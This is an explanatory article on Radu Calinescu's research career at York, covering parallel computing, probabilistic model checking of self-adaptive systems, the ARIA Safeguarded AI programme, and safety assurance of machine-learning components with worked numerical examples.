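# Radu Calinescu's career in formal verification and assurance at the University of York

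## Education, posts before York, and the research team at York

Radu Calinescu is Professor of Computer Science at the University of York, where he leads the Trustworthy Adaptive and Autonomous Systems and Processes research team (TASP). The team develops mathematical methods and software to show, before deployment and during operation, that robots and other autonomous systems will behave acceptably. On his current homepage, *Radu Calinescu*, he says the aim is to make such systems "verifiably safe, resilient and responsible".

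Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a model of a system, or the system itself, has a precisely stated property, for example that a robot arm always stops when a person comes within reach. Assurance is broader. It uses argument and evidence, which may include a proof, to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A self-adaptive system monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its configuration or behaviour to keep meeting its requirements. Calinescu tells prospective students in *Dr Radu Calinescu: PhD projects in Computer Science* that these requirements may also change.

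A proof about one configuration of a system may not apply after the system reconfigures itself. Much of Calinescu's research concerns this problem, which he came to fairly late, through work on parallel computing and data centres.

### Iași and Oxford

Calinescu took his first degree, a diploma in computer science, in Iași in north-eastern Romania. Most of his earliest papers, from 1992 and the years just after, concern load balancing, which means sharing work among networked machines so that none sits idle while others have a queue. According to the University of Oxford's publication list, *Radu Calinescu*, he and Dan Grigoras presented load-balancing schemes at three successive World Transputer Congresses, from 1993 to 1995. (The transputer was a processor designed to be linked with others to form parallel machines.) One of the schemes used a self-organising neural network. He and David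 Evans published a model of load balancing for computer clusters in the journal *Parallel Computing* in 1994.

By the spring of 1995 Calinescu was writing technical reports at Oxford, where he took his doctorate (DPhil) on program loops. Scientific programs spend most of their running time repeating the same few instructions over large arrays of numbers, often with one loop inside another, and a parallel computer can finish sooner by spreading the repetitions over many processors. Arranging this by hand for each new machine was expensive. Some researchers hoped to avoid it with compilers that would parallelise old code automatically, others with programming models that would hide the differences between machines. Calinescu's published thesis, *Architecture-Independent Loop Parallelisation* (2000), combined the two approaches.

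He built on the bulk-synchronous parallel model, or BSP. A BSP program runs as a series of supersteps. In each superstep every processor computes with the data it already holds, the processors exchange messages, and then all of them wait at a barrier until the slowest has finished. In the usual form of the model, the time for one superstep is

w + h·g + l

where w is the largest amount of computation that any one processor does, h is the largest number of data words that any one processor sends or receives, g is the time the machine needs per word of communication, and l is the time it needs for the barrier. The quantities w and h depend on the program and on how many processors share the work. The quantities g and l depend on the machine, and someone can measure them once and write them down. Adding up the supersteps then gives a prediction of the running time on a machine where nobody has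 yet run the program.

Suppose, for example, that a superstep needs 1,000,000 operations per processor and an exchange of 10,000 words. With g and l measured in operation times, it takes 1,090,000 units on a machine with g = 4 and l = 50,000, and 1,900,000 on a machine with a network ten times slower (g = 40, l = 500,000). The code is the same in both cases, so a programmer can tell before buying the second machine that the extra time comes from communication.

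In his thesis, Calinescu showed how to turn ordinary sequential loops into programs of this kind. His method first analyses data dependence, which means checking whether one repetition of a loop needs a result that another produces. Many loops then match a template for which he had already worked out a good parallel schedule. In a "wavefront" loop, for instance, each cell of a grid depends on its neighbours above and to the left, so the cells along a diagonal can be computed at the same time. For other loops, he gave a general procedure that looks for possible parallelism, divides the data and the computation, and inserts the communication and the barriers. He implemented the strategy in a tool, BSPscheduler, and tried the approach on standard numerical problems including matrix multiplication, LU decomposition (a common step in solving systems of linear equations) and iteration over a grid.

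The thesis won a Distinguished Dissertation award from the British Computer Society (BCS), and Springer published it in the series of that name. BCS says in *Distinguished dissertations* that it has featured only a little over forty dissertations since 1990. The thesis contains no formal verification in the sense given above, but in his later work Calinescu kept its practice of building a small model with a few measurable parameters and using it to compute how a system will perform.

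### Sychron and the return to Oxford

Calinescu spent the next six years at Sychron Ltd, an Oxford University spin-out that made software for managing data centres. His York staff page, *Prof Radu Calinescu*, lists him as Senior Software Engineer in 1999, Technical Manager from 2000 to 2002, and Technical Architect and Senior Development Manager from 2003 to 2005.

He is a named inventor on two US patent applications. The company filed the earlier one, *Distributed System Providing Scalable Methodology for Real-Time Control of Server Pools* (Hill, McColl and colleagues, 2004), in November 2003. It starts from the problem of wasted server capacity. Firms gave each layer of an online service (the web pages, the application behind them, the database behind that) its own pool of servers, with spare capacity in each pool for busy periods. The pools could not easily share capacity, and a server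 might on average use only a fifth of its processing power.

Under their method, an administrator writes a policy, which may guarantee an application a percentage of the available resources or a fixed quantity, and may change priorities automatically when certain events occur. Each machine tracks the resources its programs request and those it has free. The machines exchange these figures, more than once a second if the user wishes, and each allocates its own resources according to the policy and the latest figures. The second patent application, by Calinescu and Jonathan Hill, was published in July 2005 and also concerns policy-based allocation.

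A data centre run in this way is a self-adaptive system by the definition above, although the industry's word at the time was "autonomic". Calinescu's web pages at Oxford and York give the title of his thesis as "Autonomic-Independent Loop Parallelisation", but "Autonomic" must be a slip. After he left the company, he took up the question of whether anyone could calculate beforehand that a policy would have the effect its writer wanted.

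He went back to Oxford in July 2005 and worked until December 2007 as a Research Officer on CancerGrid, a British research initiative. With Jim Davies, Jeremy Gibbons, Steve Harris and others, he worked on software for cancer trials, including a system for querying data across several trials at once. In their model-driven approach, the developer describes a trial in a formal model, and tools generate much of the software from that description. From 2005 to 2009 Calinescu also taught part-time on Oxford's Software Engineering Programme.

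He also continued his Sychron line of work during this time. In his Oxford biography, *Radu Calinescu*, he describes a general-purpose framework for developing autonomic systems from models that built on his industry experience. A paper on the framework's implementation won a best paper award at a conference on autonomic and autonomous systems in 2008.

In January 2008 he became a Senior Research Officer on Large-Scale Complex IT Systems (LSCITS), a national programme funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Its five founders included Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford and John McDermid of York. According to the University of Oxford's *Predictable Software Systems*, the Oxford strand aimed, among other things, to automate the verification of systems that adapt to their circumstances and to synthesise policies from specifications. That was close to the question Sychron's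 policies had left open. In 2009 Calinescu and Kwiatkowska published a paper on using quantitative analysis to run autonomic IT systems, which became a starting point for his research on probabilistic verification.

### The aero-engine paper

The same programme brought him into contact with York. In September 2009 he and Kwiatkowska published *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* with Zeshan Kurd, Tim Kelly and John McDermid, all members of York's High Integrity Systems Engineering group. The paper is about how a jet engine with controllers that learn could be certified.

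The established approach was to fix bounds on a controller's behaviour before the engine entered service and let the controller learn only within them. One of the main dangers in a jet engine is surge, an aerodynamic instability that can cut thrust or destroy the engine, so the bounds keep the engine away from it. But the right bounds depend on the situation. In the paper's example, the normal objectives are a surge margin of 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature of 813 °C. If the aircraft is about to hit something, these relax to 1% and 1,730 °C, because maximum thrust is then safest and keeping to the normal figures could make a collision more likely.

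Kurd and colleagues therefore propose that the engine's software should manage risk in flight. The top layer of their design determines which safety objectives currently matter most and searches for controller settings to meet them. The middle layer applies the settings and requests new ones when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The bottom layer consists of the controllers. Before new settings reach the controllers, a "safety discriminator" tests them on a detailed model of the engine and rejects them if the present or predicted risk is too high.

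They also sketch the safety argument such a design would need. Someone would have to show that the system can determine the current level of risk and find a response that introduces no new risk in the time available, that the controllers will comply, and that the whole arrangement suits its intended conditions. They think good performance in trials would not be enough for certification. By unexpected conditions they mean ones that should not occur but that engineers can foresee and analyse in advance, such as an overheated turbine blade, which maintenance ought to prevent. The argument does not cover conditions that nobody thought of.

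The paper proposed an approach and illustrated parts of it with a simulated Rolls-Royce engine. It acknowledges that the approach depends on how faithful the engine model is, and that checking every candidate setting against the model takes time. It leaves the assurance of the model and of the automatically generated safety policies to future work. The paper nevertheless contains most of what Calinescu went on to do at York, with a running system that queries a model of itself and a safety argument that relies on the results.

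He moved to Aston University in Birmingham as a Lecturer in October 2009 and stayed until 2012. His connection with the LSCITS group continued through an EPSRC project on cloud computing, which began in October 2010, and a joint article in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2012. *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2012) argued that software engineering's usual reductionism, understanding a whole by taking it apart, fails once systems become complex enough. Its eight authors included Kelly, McDermid and Richard Paige of York.

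### York and the TASP team

Calinescu joined York in 2012 as Senior Lecturer in Large-Scale Complex IT Systems, a title that reflected the programme's name. He later became a member of Kelly and McDermid's group. He was a Reader, the rank below professor, by October 2020, when the University of York (2020) announced that he was leading a national research project on resilient autonomous systems. He was promoted to Professor between then and 25 May 2022, when he gave his inaugural lecture, *Resilient autonomous systems: Vision and challenges*.

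The aims of his team have shifted over the years. *Trustworthy Adaptive and Autonomous Systems & Processes*, an older University of York page with news up to February 2021, describes TASP's subject as formal approaches and supporting tools for engineering systems and processes, including robots, embedded and cloud systems, web services and critical business processes. The current homepage doesn't mention business processes or cloud computing in its description of the team. It divides the research into theory, engineering and assurance, and social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements, with a further strand that tests the results on robots and other "embodied-AI" systems in healthcare, assistive care and forest monitoring. The paper titles on the bibliography site CSAuthors show the same shift. Around 2013 and 2014, many of them are about moving software to the cloud,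 and ten years later they are about robots that help people dress, emergency-department triage and reinforcement learning.

Defence money paid for a good part of the early work. In about 2020, Calinescu listed fourteen projects in *Dr Radu Calinescu: Research*. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded six of them, on subjects such as teams of unmanned vehicles and civilian evacuation planning. Other projects had support from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, for robots to inspect fusion plant, and from Microsoft Research. The Wellcome Trust funded a small project in 2013–2014 that modelled signalling between nerve cells.

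The older TASP page puts the team's grants from EPSRC, Dstl, Lloyd's Register Foundation and the Wellcome Trust at over £2 million. A profile that the AI Standards Hub carried in April 2026 gives over £25 million and adds UK Research and Innovation (EPSRC's parent body), the Atomic Energy Authority, Microsoft Research and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to the funders. Some of the difference is real growth, but the two figures probably also count different things. The first covers grants to the team, while the second covers all grants that have supported Calinescu's research and may include large programmes that he shared with many others. The later total therefore does not measure what TASP itself had to spend. The University of Sheffield's *Dr Radu Calinescu*, a profile from his time as Reader, mentions two large programmes: the £12 million Assuring Autonomy International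 Programme (AAIP), where he led the theme on the safety of AI, and the £3 million resilience project. If the later total includes both in full, they make up £15 million of it.

Several of Calinescu's doctoral students stayed on as colleagues. Simos Gerasimou used evolutionary search to find good system designs, and Colin Paterson used observations of running software to make performance models more accurate. By about 2020, Gerasimou was a Lecturer at York, Paterson was a postdoctoral researcher there, and both were supervising doctoral students jointly with Calinescu. Paterson later worked with him on the assurance of machine learning. Ioannis Stefanakos, one of the students Gerasimou and Calinescu supervised, is now a research associate on Calinescu's hospital project.

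Calinescu's longest collaboration on self-adaptive software outside York has been with Danny Weyns of KU Leuven and Linnaeus University. Together they developed assurance cases (structured safety arguments with their evidence) that change as the software does. At York, he has worked with Richard Hawkins on safety arguments for machine learning and with Ibrahim Habli on the safety of AI in healthcare. His papers listed in the White Rose repository show that Ana Cavalcanti and Sinem Getir Yaman are his main partners in turning SLEEC requirements into rules that a computer can check. Bev Townsend was a co-investigator with Calinescu, Cavalcanti and Getir Yaman on a 2024–2025 project and also belongs to the hospital team.

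Calinescu has also co-chaired the programme committees of several conferences, including SEAMS 2020, a symposium on self-adaptive software, and SEFM 2021, on software engineering and formal methods. He was a founding member of the working group writing IEEE P2817, a guide to the verification of autonomous systems. The guide is meant to help developers design a verification process that suits their system and budget, and produce evidence for licensing and certification. In June 2026, Redfield, Mullins and colleagues reported in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2026) that the draft was "approaching completion" after six years.

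## Probabilistic verification, from one model to many

Much of Calinescu's work since 2009 builds on probabilistic model checking. An engineer describes a system as a model and states a property in a formal language. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the property holds, or the expected cost of some outcome. Calinescu mostly uses PRISM, a model checker from Oxford. The simplest kind of model is a Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities, or rates, of moving from one state to the next. The next move depends only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

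### A worked example

*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025), which introduces Calinescu's ULTIMATE framework, includes an example small enough to work out by hand. A system attempts a task, and the attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, fails with probability 0.1 and times out with probability 0.1. After a timeout, the system tries again with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives up. The goal is to calculate the probability that the task eventually succeeds.

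Call that probability P, and write p for the chance that one attempt succeeds, q for the chance that it times out and r for the chance of a retry. The task may succeed at once, with probability p. Or the attempt may time out and the system try again, with probability qr, and then the system is back where it started, with the same chance P as before. So

P = p + qrP

and therefore

P = p / (1 − qr) = 0.8 / 0.95 ≈ 0.842

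The retries raise the chance of success from 80% to about 84%. For a larger Markov chain, a model checker sets up one equation like this for each state and solves them together. The answer covers every possible path, including long runs of repeated timeouts, whereas a simulation would sample only some of the paths.

The same formula helps with design. Suppose the task must succeed at least 85% of the time, which a PRISM user can write as P≥0.85 [F success], where F means "eventually". The system above doesn't meet this requirement, but if the designer can choose r, the formula shows that retrying after 59% of timeouts is enough. This is a very simple case of controller synthesis, in which a program constructs a system's decision rules so that its model meets the requirements.

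### Verification at runtime

Engineers usually do such calculations before a system enters service. In *Using Quantitative Analysis to Implement Autonomic IT Systems*, Calinescu and Kwiatkowska (2009) used them to adjust a system while it runs. Their software updates a Markov chain with the latest measurements from the system, uses PRISM to predict the effect of each available setting, and applies the best one.

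They tried it on a simulated Fujitsu disk drive. The drive draws 0.95 watts when idle and 0.13 when asleep, but waking it takes 7 joules, so a sleep of less than about nine seconds wastes energy. Every ten seconds, the software computed the expected power use and number of waiting requests for 21 different probabilities of going to sleep when idle. It picked the probability that best fitted the user's stated trade-off between energy and speed.

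Calinescu and Kwiatkowska compared their method with two standard rules: sleep after a fixed idle time, or sleep at once and wake when a set number of requests have queued up. Even when each rule was given its best setting in hindsight, their method did better over a broad range of trade-offs and used about 2% of a desktop computer's processor time. It had no advantage where leaving the disk awake was best. The simulated requests followed the same kind of random pattern as those in the model, so the experiment could not show how well the method works when the model is wrong.

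Their other case, also simulated, came from the business of Calinescu's former employer, Sychron. Three groups of servers in a data centre, with different priorities, each needed enough machines to reach a target availability. PRISM examined every possible allocation in at most 30 seconds, much less than the time it takes to set up a server. This partly answered the question raised by Sychron's policies, because an administrator could now calculate what a policy would achieve, provided that the failure and repair rates in the model were right.

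Calinescu, Carlo Ghezzi, Kwiatkowska and Raffaela Mirandola made the general case in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (2012), an article in *Communications of the ACM*. They start from the form that a correctness argument takes:

S, D ⊨ R

The specification of the software (S), together with assumptions about the world it works in (D), implies the requirements (R). If the assumptions are false or stop being true, this argument no longer applies, even if the software hasn't changed. Traditionally, the software then goes back to its developers. But some systems have to run continuously and adapt as soon as conditions change, so the four authors want the software itself to keep D up to date and redo the verification.

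Their example is a service that looks after patients at a distance. One component analyses a patient's data, and 12% of its results call for an alarm. The analysis fails 0.15% of the time and the alarm service 4% of the time. One requirement is that the probability of an analysis leading to a failed alarm is at most 0.005. At these rates it is

(1 − 0.0015) × 0.12 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0048

so the system passes. If the alarm service's failure rate rises to 4.2%, the result is just over 0.005 and the system no longer complies. Hardly anyone would notice such a small change without a model.

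In the design that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the software updates its estimates of the failure rates as it observes successes and failures. When the model shows a violation, the software looks for a combination of alternative providers that would satisfy all the requirements and switches to it. It can sometimes act before any harm occurs. For example, if an alarm fails after a patient has pressed the button, the revised failure rate may show that alarms following an analysis have also become too unreliable, although none of those has failed yet.

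Running a model checker repeatedly takes time, and in 2012 Calinescu and his co-authors considered the delay acceptable only for small and medium-sized systems. They pointed to two ways of reducing it. Ghezzi and others had shown how to derive a formula like the one above in advance, so that the running system only has to put in new numbers. Kwiatkowska and others had shown how to reuse results for the parts of a model that had not changed, which made verification up to a hundred times faster.

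The article's claim of "irrefutable proof" that the reconfigured software meets its requirements is too strong, because the proof applies to the model, which uses the failure rates the software has estimated so far.

### Uncertain probabilities

Small errors in those estimates can produce larger errors in the answer. A system that repeats a step with probability 0.98 goes through it 50 times on average, but if the true probability is 0.99, the average is 100. *FACT* (Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson, 2016) addresses this problem with a model checker that gives a range instead of a single number.

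In the worked example, suppose the figure of 0.8 came from 80 successes in 100 trials. The usual 95% confidence interval for p then runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. If only p is uncertain, dividing by 0.95 gives a range for P of about 0.76 to 0.92. P may therefore fall short of a requirement of 80%, which the single figure of 0.842 seemed to meet.

Normally q and r are uncertain too, and FACT handles several unknown probabilities together. It uses PRISM to derive the formula for the property, computes confidence intervals for the unknown probabilities from the observations, and finds the lowest and highest values the formula can take within those intervals. The probabilities of a choice's outcomes, such as success, failure and timeout, must add up to one, so FACT treats them as a set. It requires different sets to be statistically independent. For 95% confidence overall with two sets, it uses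 a confidence level of about 97.5% for each, because 0.975 × 0.975 ≈ 0.95.

An unequal split sometimes works better. In the example, moving r from 0 to 1 only moves P from 0.80 to 0.89, so a wide interval for r has little effect on the result. FACT could use 99% confidence for r and 96% for the other set, which would narrow the interval for p and probably the final range. *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (Calinescu, Ghezzi, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), which supplies the theory behind FACT, reports case studies in which searching for better splits narrowed the results by up to 14%. The search is slow, so it is off by default, and users typically turn it on when a requirement's threshold falls inside the range.

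The 2016 paper gives the example of a service that completed 3,747 calls and timed out on 125, with a retry after one timeout in ten. The best single estimate of the probability that a call never succeeds is 2.9%, which would satisfy a requirement of at most 3%. But an ordinary 95% interval, carried through the formula, runs from about 2.4% to 3.4%, so even nearly 4,000 observations are not enough to establish whether the service meets the requirement. Calinescu and colleagues tested five systems, including a web application and two communication protocols, and in many of the tests single estimates suggested that a requirement was met when the data supported this only at low confidence. The largest model had 13 unknown probabilities, and most of the intervals took three to five seconds to compute.

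### Several vehicles

When one control loop manages a whole group of machines, the group loses its controller if the computer running the loop fails, and a joint model of all the machines quickly becomes too big to analyse. In *Self-Adaptive Software with Decentralised Control Loops* (2015), Calinescu, Gerasimou and Banks addressed both problems with a method called DECIDE. Alec Banks worked at Dstl, and the Ministry of Defence sponsored the research.

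Their example is a team of unmanned underwater vehicles that must together take 1,000 sufficiently accurate measurements a minute, using as little energy as possible. Each vehicle uses a model of itself to calculate a short list of contributions it can make. One vehicle with two sensors could take 94 measurements using 435 joules, 193 using 535, or 279 using 984. Sensor speeds vary, so the vehicle calculates these figures to hold in at least 95% of expected conditions.

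The vehicles exchange their lists, and each works out which combination meets the target using the least energy. All use the same procedure and lists, so they reach the same division of labour without a leader. With four vehicles like the one above, three would take 279 measurements each and one would take 193, for a total of 1,030 measurements using 3,487 joules. From then on, each vehicle checks only its own model and adjusts its speed and sensors to complete its share of the work. The team divides the work again only when a vehicle can't complete its share, or when one joins, drops out or recovers.

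In simulations, a team of three vehicles recovered from failures within 0.8 seconds of the start of the check that found them. It used 18–21% more energy than an unbuildable ideal system whose sensors never varied. Dividing the work took less than 0.2 seconds even for 32 vehicles, whereas a central controller took more than 4,200 seconds for two. Calinescu and colleagues estimate that it would take 983 days for three. They tested DECIDE on only this application and say that it does not suit systems whose members constantly join and leave.

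### ULTIMATE

DECIDE can model each vehicle separately because the vehicles' contributions add up. In many systems the parts affect one another in more complicated ways, and no single type of model suits every part. The main example in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, a robot that helps a person dress, takes four models to describe.

The framework accepts several types of probabilistic model. A discrete-time Markov chain suits a sequence of steps, and a continuous-time one suits events that can happen at any time, such as breakdowns. A Markov decision process adds choices, such as whether to retry. In a partially observable version, the system has to choose without being able to observe its true state, as when a robot can't detect whether a person is uncomfortable. A stochastic game adds other parties who make their own choices. Model checkers already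 existed for these types, but none could analyse a mixture of them in which one model depends on another.

One model depends on another when it uses a number computed by analysing the other. For example, if the worked example models a robot pulling on a sleeve, the retry probability r might depend on whether the person is willing to go on. An analyst could first compute r from a second model, of the person, and then use it in the model of the task to compute P.

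Sometimes the dependency runs both ways. People may be more willing to continue with a robot that usually succeeds. Suppose, with an invented figure, that r = 0.6 × P. Now neither model can go first, and the two equations need a joint solution:

P = 0.8 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.6P)

The only solution that is a valid probability is P ≈ 0.843, with r ≈ 0.506. ULTIMATE therefore has to trace which models a question depends on, analyse the models that supply values before the models that use them, and solve for the values together where the dependencies form a loop. Doing this by hand would be slow and error-prone with models of different types and hundreds of states.

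ULTIMATE infers external parameters, which are values that no model supplies, from data and expert knowledge. It can use observed frequencies alone, or Bayesian inference, which combines them with an earlier estimate. The choice matters most when there is little data. For example, three successes in five trials give a frequency of 0.6. If an expert's earlier judgement carries the weight of nine successes in ten trials, the combined estimate is 12 out of 15, or 0.8. If the expert is wrong, five trials would do little to correct the estimate.

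ULTIMATE verified the paper's five case studies on a laptop in times ranging from 0.03 to 3.10 seconds. At that speed, a robot could recheck its plan between stages of a task, but not in the middle of a movement. The times exclude building the models, which is probably most of the work. The research appeared in April 2026 at the International Conference on Software Engineering, where Calinescu and Kwiatkowska had presented their paper in 2009.

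### The Safeguarded AI grant

ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, supports ULTIMATE through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA lists ULTIMATE among the programme's 22 projects on theory. Together, these projects aim to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write "world models" (mathematical models of a system and its surroundings), safety specifications, and proof certificates. A certificate is evidence that a computer can check efficiently to confirm that a controller meets its specification in the world model.

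The programme began with the idea that powerful AI should act in safety-critical settings only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it proposes. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so paying a team to develop specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. The programme cancelled that phase and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment) and made cybersecurity its first area of application. Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

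ARIA says the theory and tooling teams will keep the same contracts, funding and objectives, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. The change probably affects ULTIMATE's prospects. A dressing robot is a cyber-physical system, the broad kind of system the programme first planned to use for its demonstrations, but it is quite different from the secure software that the programme now puts first. Ammann also hopes for a single mathematical foundation that can express every kind of model, including those with infinitely many states. ULTIMATE already works, but it is more modest because it connects types of model that engineers already use.

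### The model and the real system

Ammann writes that as computers do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. In the worked example, an assumption can fail even when all the numbers are right. If the timeouts come from network outages that last several minutes, an immediate retry will also time out, and the true chance of success is close to 0.80, not 0.842. The structure of the Markov chain is wrong because it treats the second attempt as independent of the first. More data on first attempts would only narrow FACT's interval around the wrong answer.

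Runtime monitoring helps when a known probability drifts, as with the failing alarm service, but it can't by itself add a state that the modeller left out. If the dressing robot's model has no state for a sleeve caught on a wristwatch, every calculation gives that event a probability of zero, however carefully ULTIMATE combines the four models. Engineers have to find such gaps by trying the robot with people, or by having it raise an alert when its observations don't fit the model.

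## Assuring systems that contain machine learning

The argument S, D ⊨ R begins with a specification of the software, but nobody has written one for a trained neural network. For example, a network might be trained to find stop signs in images from a car's camera. Each high-definition frame consists of about 6.2 million numbers (1,920 × 1,080 pixels, with three colour values each). No engineer can state which combinations of those numbers show a stop sign in all weathers, from all angles and behind any branch. Instead, developers collect labelled examples, and a training program adjusts the network until it fits them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the data in effect replace the detailed specification.

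Formal verification can prove little about a neural network without a specification. One property mathematicians can state precisely is local robustness, which means that a small change to an input does not change the network's answer. But a robust network can still be wrong, misreading a sign and every similar image in the same way. Paterson and colleagues add that such proofs still require too much computation for many networks used in industry, and that a mathematically small change may not correspond to a real change, such as fog.

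Calinescu worked on this problem as leader of the AAIP's theme on the safety of AI. He lists himself as principal investigator of the programme's Safety of AI Techniques project for 2018–2022. He also led York's part in two AAIP projects for 2019–2021: CSI:Cobot, on industrial robots that work beside people, and Safe-SCAD, on cars that share control with their drivers.

### The lifecycle survey

His first large contribution was the survey *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), which appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2021. Rob Ashmore worked at Dstl. The survey divides the building of a machine-learning component into four stages and examines what evidence developers could collect at each.

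| Stage | Main work | What it must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Collect, label and clean data, and add artificial samples where real ones are scarce or dangerous to obtain | Separate data sets for training and verification |
| Model learning | Choose a type of model and train it | A model that performs well enough to verify |
| Model verification | Test the model on data it has not met, and prove properties where possible | Evidence that the model meets its requirements |
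| Model deployment | Combine the model with ordinary software, then monitor and update it | A working system |

A failure at the third stage sends the developers back to collect better data or train again.

Ashmore and colleagues found that most earlier surveys dealt with a single stage or a single kind of machine learning and did not discuss assurance. The few about safety concentrated on verifying neural networks, on reinforcement learning or on cars. Developers could read much more about testing a finished network than about justifying the data used to develop it. The survey by Ashmore and colleagues helped to fill this gap by identifying four properties that the data need: relevance to the setting, completeness, balance between classes, and accuracy.

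The survey reflects how machine learning was used when it was written. Its everyday examples are smartphone cameras and automatic translation, and it describes a developer who gathers data and trains a model for one job. A company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model has little control over the first two stages, gathering the data and training the model.

### From a survey to a safety argument

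The survey dealt with evidence, but an assurance case also needs an argument. In 2020, Chiara Picardi, Paterson, Hawkins, Calinescu and a fifth author published a set of argument patterns for machine learning. A pattern is a reusable outline of a safety argument, with blanks for the details of a particular system. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test report, can support each one directly.

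*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) followed with a full method, and the 2025 paper is its journal account. AMLAS has six stages. In the first two, which are new, developers identify which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the machine-learning component, then translate these into targets for training and testing. The last four match the survey's stages. Each stage has its own argument pattern, so developers build the safety case as they develop the component.

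Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with the stop-sign detector. Their analysis of the car leads to three requirements:

- within 80 metres of a stop sign on the car's path, the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames;
- it must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames;
- it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

For the network, they turn these three requirements into a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a standard score that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position. Because one score replaces three requirements, the developers have to show that reaching it satisfies all three. The network must also reach it across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

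The developers need samples for every combination of conditions that can occur within those ranges, and the example allows up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If they use pictures from Germany, they must remove signs that don't exist on British roads. If too few images show heavy rain, they add synthetic ones. The verification data, which must stay separate from development, deliberately include a disproportionate number of hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

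The limits on single-frame errors are less strict than they look. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so the software that decides when to brake has to combine evidence from many frames. That works well if the errors are random, but dirt on the lens or a branch across the sign could cause the same error in every frame. The detector's percentages are therefore useful only with an analysis of the rest of the car.

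The stop-sign figures are illustrations, not measurements from a real vehicle. Paterson and colleagues also report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The method is mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples before deployment, and the paper largely leaves out generative AI such as large language models. AMLAS adds to established safety engineering without replacing it. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues take the same position in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024).

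### Controllers that allow for mistakes

Even a well-assured detector will sometimes be wrong, and the rest of the system has to act on its output. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that models the neural network's mistakes as another source of randomness in a Markov chain.

In their first case study, a mobile robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. At each waypoint, a small network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and a controller decides whether the robot should go on or wait and look again. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing its journey without a collision, and should not take longer than necessary.

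DeepDECS first measures how often the network errs. It also runs one or more checks on each prediction and counts the errors separately for each result. One check tests whether the network's confidence, after a correction for overconfidence, is at least 80%. Another tests local robustness. When only the confidence check was used, 28,843 of 49,000 test cases passed.

| True situation | Correct when the check passed | Correct when it failed |
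|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 2,302 of 2,482 (93%) | 2,786 of 3,139 (89%) |
| Not on a collision course | 25,095 of 26,361 (95%) | 8,571 of 17,018 (50%) |

When no collision was coming and the check failed, the network did no better than a coin toss.

Next, an engineer writes a Markov chain for a robot with perfect perception. A software tool then adds the predictions, the check results and their measured probabilities. In this larger model, the controller's choices can depend on the prediction and the check, but not on the true situation, which a real robot wouldn't know.

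In the last step, controller synthesis, a search program tries different probabilities of waiting after each combination of prediction and check result. PRISM calculates the collision risk and journey time for each resulting controller. The program discards controllers that break the requirement and keeps those that no other controller beats on both safety and speed. The user then chooses among them.

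A simplified calculation shows why the check is useful. The other machine is nearby 80% of the time, and on a collision course in 25% of those cases. A robot that never waits therefore collides with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which breaks the requirement. Suppose instead that it goes on only if nothing is nearby, or if the network predicts no collision and the check passes. The test data contain 5,621 collision courses and 43,379 other cases, so at each look the robot

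- sets off into a collision with probability 0.2 × 180/5,621 ≈ 0.0064;
- sets off safely with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 25,095/43,379 ≈ 0.547;
- otherwise waits and looks again.

The probability that it eventually collides is

0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.547) ≈ 0.012

Each wait takes 5 time units, and the robot spends about 4 units waiting on average. A controller without the check could reach the same collision risk only by also waiting after most predictions of no collision, and it would then spend nearly 13 units waiting.

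In the full search, Calinescu and colleagues also found that controllers using either check came closer to the performance of those with perfect perception. Using both checks was best, though the second added much less than the first. The search took under an hour on a laptop. For comparison, they designed controllers as if the network were always right. These controllers' predicted performance differed from their actual performance, and only two of the predicted results met the 0.9 requirement.

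The second case study, from Safe-SCAD, concerns cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, using eye movements, heart rate, skin response and data from the car. The controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, sound and vibration alerts, and must limit both the risk and the nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip. There were too many possible controllers to try, so an evolutionary search ran for five hours on five processors. The controllers it found met both limits, whereas those designed on the assumption of a perfect network were all predicted to exceed at least one. Here the confidence check helped much more than the robustness check. Running both checks took about 0.11 seconds per prediction, well within the 30 seconds a UN regulation allows for detecting that a driver is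 unavailable.

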